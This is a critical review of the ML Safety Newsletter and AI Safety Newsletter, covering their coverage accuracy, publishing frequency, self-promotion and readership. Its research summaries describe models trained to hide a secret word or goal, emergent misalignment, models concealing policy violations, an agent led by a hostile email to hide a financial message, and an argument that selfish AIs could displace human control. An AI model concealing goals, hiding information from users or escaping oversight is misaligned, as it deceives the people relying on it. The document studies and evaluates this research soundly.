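Neither measure is about safety in the sense of the 2021 agenda, since neither tests a protection or detects a fault. CAIS justifies the index in *AI Safety Newsletter #65* by saying it will inform policy, research and business. That is reasonable, but a well-known benchmark of paid work also gives developers a target, and CAIS elsewhere asks researchers to watch for such side effects.

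### Activation oracles and narrow training

Like the tuned lens of MLSN #9, the monitoring method in MLSN #18 reads a model's activations. It uses an activation oracle, a second language model that takes the activations as input and answers questions about them, such as "what is the model's goal?", in ordinary language.

The idea began with LatentQA, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed in late 2024. They trained their model only to recover information from the subject's system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. This is of limited use for finding a goal that the subject learned in training and that no prompt mentions. A team led by Anthropic and the research group Truthful AI kept the design but trained their model on a larger and more varied set of questions.

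In one test, the researchers trained a model to hint at a secret word, "tree", without revealing it, and the oracle extracted the word from the activations alone. In another, the oracle sometimes detected that a model had learned to give harmful advice, without access to any of the model's conversation. Across several tasks and models of different sizes, oracles did about as well as the leading alternatives, which included methods based on a model's internals and methods based only on its answers to questions.

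MLSN #18 incorrectly says that the researchers trained the oracles to find hidden knowledge such as the secret word. In the paper, the oracles' training included no activations from a fine-tuned model, so finding the word tested whether their skill would transfer. This makes the result more impressive. Transfer also matters for the method's purpose, since an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no examples of it to train on.

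CAIS concludes that it is possible to audit models for "any hidden goals developed in training". That claim is much too broad for a method that worked in some cases, but CAIS gives the limits in the next sentence. The researchers had tested the oracles only on fairly small models, and had planted the harmful behavior and the secrets themselves. It was an open question whether oracles would find a goal that arose by accident in a leading model.

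A later report found activation oracles hard to use. This is not surprising, because the researchers in the tests knew the secret word and could check the oracle's answer. An oracle is a language model and will answer almost any question fluently, so someone who applies it to an unfamiliar model needs another way to tell whether its answer is a real finding or a guess.

The other main finding in MLSN #18, that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior elsewhere, suggests why auditors want such tools. Truthful AI fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to give the 1838 names of American birds. The model then took on the dialect and opinions of the period in conversations unrelated to birds. It described the electric telegraph as a recent invention and assumed the gender roles of the time. The same group had earlier found "emergent misalignment", in which a model fine-tuned to write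 insecure code became harmful in general. Anthropic researchers saw something similar in models trained to cheat on their tasks.

The researchers hypothesize that a model learns the simplest rule that fits its new training data. "I live in 1838" is simpler than "I live in the present but use old bird names when asked", and fits the examples equally well. A further experiment supports this. The researchers trained a model on details about the kindly robot of the later *Terminator* films. When told that the year was 1984, the year of the first film, the model behaved like that film's murderous robot, although the fine-tuning data contained neither the date nor any malice.

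This is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep a model safe by screening its training data. A filter like the one in MLSN #16 can remove dangerous knowledge because it appears in the text, but the filter cannot remove a disposition that the model infers from harmless sentences. MLSN #18 draws this conclusion for fine-tuning data and adds that nobody knows how often such effects arise from ordinary data that wasn't chosen to produce them.

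### Honesty in the issues of 2026

MLSN #19 discussed honesty, covering OpenAI's work on confessions. In a quarter of the training episodes, GPT-5 did a task and then reported whether it had complied with OpenAI's safety policy. A separate model judged the report, and GPT-5 earned reward for accuracy, whether or not it had broken the policy. The researchers kept these episodes separate from training on ordinary tasks. If confessing reduced the model's reward, training would favor models that conceal violations as well as models that follow the policy.

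The same issue has the clearest mismatch between a summary line and its text. According to the summary line, an increasing number of users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, "are becoming disempowered" by their conversations. The researchers had looked for signs such as a distorted view of reality or a user handing over personal decisions. But according to the text, actual disempowerment is hard to measure from chats alone, and the rise over time was only in the potential for it. That rise was found in conversations on which users had left feedback, which may differ from the rest.

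MLSN #20, *AI Wellbeing*, covers a test of whether models object to false claims. Researchers at ETH Zurich and the institute INSAIT altered theorems from recent mathematics papers to make them subtly false, then asked models to prove them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 18.5% with this instruction and 71% when asked to "prove or disprove" the theorems. The Center for AI Safety treats the benchmark as a measure of honesty. The jump suggests that Gemini could find many of the errors but didn't point them out unless the prompt allowed for disproof, though a low score alone could come from inaccuracy.

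### Coverage of the editors' own research

At least ten issues feature work by Hendrycks or CAIS. MLSN #2 includes a project on morality in text adventure games. MLSN #3 includes two of Hendrycks's papers, one on mixing fractals into training pictures and one with images of unfamiliar species. Hendrycks coauthored Autocast, which is in MLSN #6. MLSN #7 includes papers on predicting wellbeing and on backdoors that are harder to detect. MLSN #9 includes MACHIAVELLI and Hendrycks's argument about natural selection and AI, and MLSN #10 includes a benchmark of unforeseen attacks and an overview of catastrophic risks. Later examples are in #17, #19, #20 and #21.

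Some of this is hard to avoid when a prolific researcher edits a newsletter about a small field. MLSN #15, #16 and #18 lead with other groups' work. But both filtering projects in #16 used WMDP, which CAIS helped create, and the issue doesn't mention the connection.

The early issues seldom drew attention to who wrote a paper. *MLSN #1* refers to "this paper" and what "they" did, and the contents lists of #2, #7, #9 and #10 give subjects without names. Hendrycks's papers were treated like everyone else's, but a reader would often have had to open a paper to learn that the editor had written it.

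The connection was even closer in MLSN #17, which covered the *Remote Labor Index*, a paper Blair co-wrote. An event page from Mox, a venue in San Francisco, lists Blair among the CAIS speakers presenting it. The issue's summary line calls the index and the intelligence test "new metrics" without naming their makers. Three weeks earlier, AISN had named the makers of the index in the heading "CAIS and Scale AI release Remote Labor Index".

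Since MLSN #19, CAIS has disclosed its part in research the newsletter covers. That issue lists CAIS among the institutions behind a paper on model theft. MLSN #20 opens its first item with "we measure", and MLSN #21, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, describes its lead item as "a new CAIS paper". CAIS also promoted the subjects of the lead items in its *CAIS Research Roundup* (2026), so by this point the newsletter was partly an outlet for CAIS's own results.

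The newsletter openly credits CAIS for its own studies, but this does not replace the criticism an outside reviewer might offer. The CAIS study in MLSN #20 measures "functional wellbeing", meaning behavior that would indicate pleasure or suffering in a being whose moral status is clear. The researchers searched for the inputs that models rate highest and lowest, and found that some models rated the worst inputs as worse than a large-scale nuclear war. CAIS presents this as evidence of preferences alien to human values. But the extreme ratings could be scoring errors, which Hendrycks warned in his own agenda that such searches tend to find. The highest-rated inputs also changed how models acted and led them to seek more, which is some evidence that the ratings are not just errors. The newsletter item does not discuss this possibility of error.

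The study of political bias in MLSN #21 found that models often help with a request from one side but not with its counterpart, or argue for one side in more slanted language. CAIS trained models to be equally helpful to both sides and equally measured in tone, and it explains well why both are necessary. A model trained only for even tone could pass the test with bland answers that make no concrete claims, and one trained only for equal helpfulness could write exaggerated arguments for both sides. The issue gives no figure for how much the training reduced the bias.

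## Frequency, readership and the separate AI Safety Newsletter

In the opening sentence of *MLSN #1*, Hendrycks described a "monthly" newsletter. He left that word out when he reused the sentence in the second issue of the ML Safety Newsletter, and it did not return in *MLSN #3*. Issues have come out much less often than once a month:

| Issue | Date |
|---|---|
| #1 | October 2021 |
| #2 to #8 | Between October 2021 and April 2023 |
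| #9 | April 2023 |
| #10 | September 13, 2023 |
| #11 to #13 | Between September 2023 and mid-2025 |
| #14 | About mid-2025 |
| #15 | August or September 2025 |
| #16 | September or October 2025 |
| #17 | November 2025 |
| #18 | About January 2026 |
| #19 | March 2026 |
| #20 | Between March and June 2026 |
| #21 | By June 2026 |

Several of these dates are estimates. MLSN #9 includes an announcement that AISN had just launched, which places the issue in April 2023. For #14, #15, #16 and #18, Reletter gives only a rough age, such as "9 months ago". It lists #17, which appeared in November 2025, as six months old, so dates based on the other ages should be accurate to within a month or two. The date of #14 is the least precise, because Reletter lists it only as "a year ago".

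At least 21 issues of MLSN appeared between October 2021 and June 2026, an average of one every 2.8 months. The first ten issues were about two and a half months apart on average, the next four about five months, and those from #17 to #21 less than two months. These recent issues each cover fewer papers than the early ones did.

The longest gap between issues almost certainly falls between #10 and #14. These issues came out about 20 months apart, so at least one of the four intervals between them lasted about five months or more, and probably longer. Dan H's forum posts include MLSN #10 in September 2023 but no other MLSN issue up to May 2024, although AISN issues appear throughout. This suggests a gap of more than seven months, but Hendrycks may have emailed an issue without posting it to the forum. The exact dates of #11, #12 and #13 are unknown. It is also unclear whether #22 has come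 out.

### The start of the AI Safety Newsletter

CAIS started the AI Safety Newsletter on April 10, 2023, shortly before the ML Safety Newsletter slowed down. In the ninth issue of the ML Safety Newsletter, CAIS introduced the new publication as more frequent, covering more than technical papers, and meant for a wider audience. It repeated the notice in the tenth issue.

The Center for AI Safety's dated list of issues shows that AISN came out weekly until early September 2023 and then about every two weeks for the rest of the year. By late 2024 it was roughly monthly, judging by Dan H's posts. Since July 21, 2026, it has come out every second Tuesday, and it reached #86 on November 24. It has averaged one issue every 16 days over the whole period.

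| | MLSN | AISN |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Technical research | News about companies, governments and incidents, with some research |
| Assumed knowledge | Machine learning | None |
| Average interval | 2.8 months | 16 days |
| Authors | Hendrycks, later with Blair | Hendrycks with a changing group of writers |
| Audio | None advertised in #16 or #21 | Podcast |

AISN may have taken up time that Hendrycks and his staff would otherwise have spent on MLSN. Between MLSN #10 and the start of May 2024, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published 13 issues of AISN. Bylines collected by CAIS show Hendrycks as a co-author of every listed issue from #2 to #33. His co-authors were a small group that at first included Oliver Z, who wrote the early hiring notice.

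The two newsletters later had largely separate writers. Nick Stockton wrote AISN with Hendrycks in the winter of 2025–26, and CAIS advertised for an editor in February 2026. Laura Hiscott is the first-named author of every AISN issue from #75 to #86 in CAIS's archive. Blair, who was writing MLSN at the time, helped with only two of those issues. MLSN became more frequent in the same period. A shortage of writers may have held it back before then, though the dates alone can't establish the cause.

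The two newsletters' subjects overlap more than the notice in MLSN #9 suggests. Recent AISN issues are mostly about politics and the AI industry, with headlines on the US midterm elections, an accord between six AI companies and the White House, and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. But the Center for AI Safety's 2026 list also includes an issue on AI wellbeing, which is the subject of MLSN #20.

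In 2023 and early 2024, AISN covered a lot of technical work, often before MLSN did. On August 1, 2023, AISN #17 covered automated attacks on chatbots' safeguards, six weeks before MLSN #10 led with such attacks. In March 2024, during MLSN's slowest period, AISN #32 discussed how to measure and reduce hazardous knowledge in language models. Researchers who wanted prompt news of CAIS's own technical results were then better off reading AISN, even though it was the newsletter for general readers.

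The two newsletters differ more in how much background knowledge readers need. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79* opens with the newsletter's standard introduction, "No technical background required". In the ML Safety Newsletter, MLSN #9 uses the terms "affine transformation" and "unembedding matrix" to describe the tuned lens without explaining either. MLSN #16, *Prophet Arena*, explains in parentheses what a prediction market is but only names the benchmarks MMLU, PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag, which is reasonable for readers who train language models and don't follow prediction markets.

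MLSN has since become easier to read. In MLSN #21, the Center for AI Safety explains prompt injection with the example of a hostile email that makes an AI agent hide a financial message from its user, at a cost of $20,000. A reader with no technical training could follow most of the issue.

AISN also has an audio edition, available on Spotify and Apple Podcasts. Three episodes from December 2025 to February 2026 run 11 to 16 minutes each. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) refers listeners to MLSN "for technical safety research" in the episode notes, and recommends it on AISN's website "For highly technical safety news". CAIS gives no figures for how many people find MLSN this way.

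### One argument in both newsletters

In April 2023 both newsletters discussed Hendrycks's argument that natural selection may favor AIs over humans. Natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, pass on their traits, and leave more or fewer successors because of those traits, so it doesn't require living things. AI agents differ from one another, and developers copy and modify the ones that do well and abandon the rest.

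Hendrycks argues that competition will therefore favor agents that are efficient and selfish. An agent is selfish in this sense if it behaves in ways that help it spread, whether or not it intends to. A company that hands more decisions to such agents may outcompete a more cautious rival, and others then have to follow. People could lose control of their future this way without any single AI system seizing power.

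A small advantage is enough if it lasts. Suppose that 1% of agents are selfish and that in every round of copying their number grows by 10% relative to the others. After n rounds, the ratio of selfish agents to the rest is:

(0.01 / 0.99) × 1.1ⁿ

After 50 rounds the selfish agents are just over half of the total.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that selfish agents will keep their advantage. For now, people decide which AI systems to copy, and they can select for other traits, as dog breeders selected for friendliness. If customers and regulators reliably reject selfish agents, the same process will favor safe ones. Hendrycks's case therefore depends on competition being strong enough to stop people from being so selective. *Robustness and Evolution*, an installment of another research digest, lists three remedies he proposed for this problem: careful design of agents' motivations,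 limits on what agents may do, and institutions that promote cooperation over competition.

MLSN #9 covers the argument in one paragraph. Most accounts of AI risk focus on a single system seeking power, whereas Hendrycks imagines many agents interacting, and the paragraph explains this difference, which helps a researcher decide whether to read the paper. But it mentions countermeasures without naming any and includes no objections. It also has no technical detail, so it could have run in AISN almost unchanged.

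AISN covered the subject in #2, on April 18. That issue's title lists natural selection between ChaosGPT, an AI agent that someone had instructed to destroy humanity, and media coverage of AI safety. AISN therefore presented the argument alongside the month's news rather than at the end of a list of papers, as MLSN did.

At the end of the year, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023) restated the argument in one sentence, saying that natural selection "will lead to selfish AIs". MLSN #9 says more carefully that selfish agents have the advantage *if* they are better at propagating themselves, and that the result *could* be a loss of human control. AISN #28 leaves out this condition, on which the argument depends. It does, however, present the paper as CAIS's own work, while MLSN #9 calls it only "this conceptual paper". AISN #28 also points readers to an opinion piece in *Time*, and MLSN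 #9 to the paper and a video.

### Subscribers and influence

CAIS reported in issue 28 of the AI Safety Newsletter (AISN) that its two newsletters had over 7,500 subscribers in December 2023. That total may count twice anyone who subscribed to both. In 2026 AISN's sign-up page listed over 23,000 subscribers for that newsletter alone, about three times the earlier total for both. Neither figure gives a separate count for MLSN, and Reletter offers subscriber numbers only to paying customers.

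Likes on Substack, which hosts both newsletters, give a rough indication of their relative readership. AISN issues #75 to #86 have 16 to 56 likes each. Reletter shows what appear to be like counts of 1 to 14 for MLSN #14 to #18, with the highest for #18. MLSN probably has the smaller audience, as one would expect of a technical digest. But few readers of any newsletter click the like button, so the ratio of likes is a poor guide to the ratio of readers.

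These numbers don't measure MLSN's influence on the ML researchers it was meant for. A subscriber may never open the emails, and may be a student, a journalist or someone who already worked on AI safety. Even a count of the ML researchers who subscribe wouldn't show whether any of them changed what they worked on. Finding that out would take a survey, or a comparison of researchers' papers before and after they subscribed.

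CAIS did gather evidence of this kind for its free computing cluster. In AISN #28, it reported that about 200 people had used the cluster for 63 safety projects and had produced 32 papers. Of the labs that answered a survey, 70% said their project would not have been possible at its current scope without the cluster. The labs used the cluster for free, so their answers may be generous, but they do concern its effect on research. The same review reports that roughly 300 researchers came to each of two ML safety social events at major AI conferences. For the newsletters, it gives only the number of subscribers.

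The review also lists both newsletters under advocacy, in a passage about informing the public, rather than under field-building. This category suits AISN but is odd for MLSN, which Hendrycks founded to build a research community.

### Other research digests

MLSN started later than other digests of safety research. Rohin Shah had started the Alignment Newsletter in 2018 and reached #167 by October 2021, close to one issue a week. Shah covered forum posts and conceptual arguments as well as papers, and usually followed a summary with a separate opinion so that readers could tell the two apart. The opinions were not always independent, since Hendrycks wrote the one on his own research agenda paper.

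*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) is closer to MLSN in subject but covers the notable papers of each month. It was still running as of its installment on the papers of January 2026. The January 2025 installment ranges from the inner workings of networks to open problems in making models forget what they have learned. Its paper of the month is about classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs separately and were trained on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules. MLSN is not meant to cover a month's research, so a researcher who relied on it alone would miss most of the field.

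The monthly digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* also does more to connect papers with one another. Its July 2025 installment discusses subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up that model's traits, even when the output is only sequences of numbers. It relates this to emergent misalignment and concludes that filtering training data by meaning may be fundamentally inadequate. MLSN #16 covered data filtering a few months later without mentioning this problem, though CAIS drew a similar conclusion from different experiments in MLSN #18.
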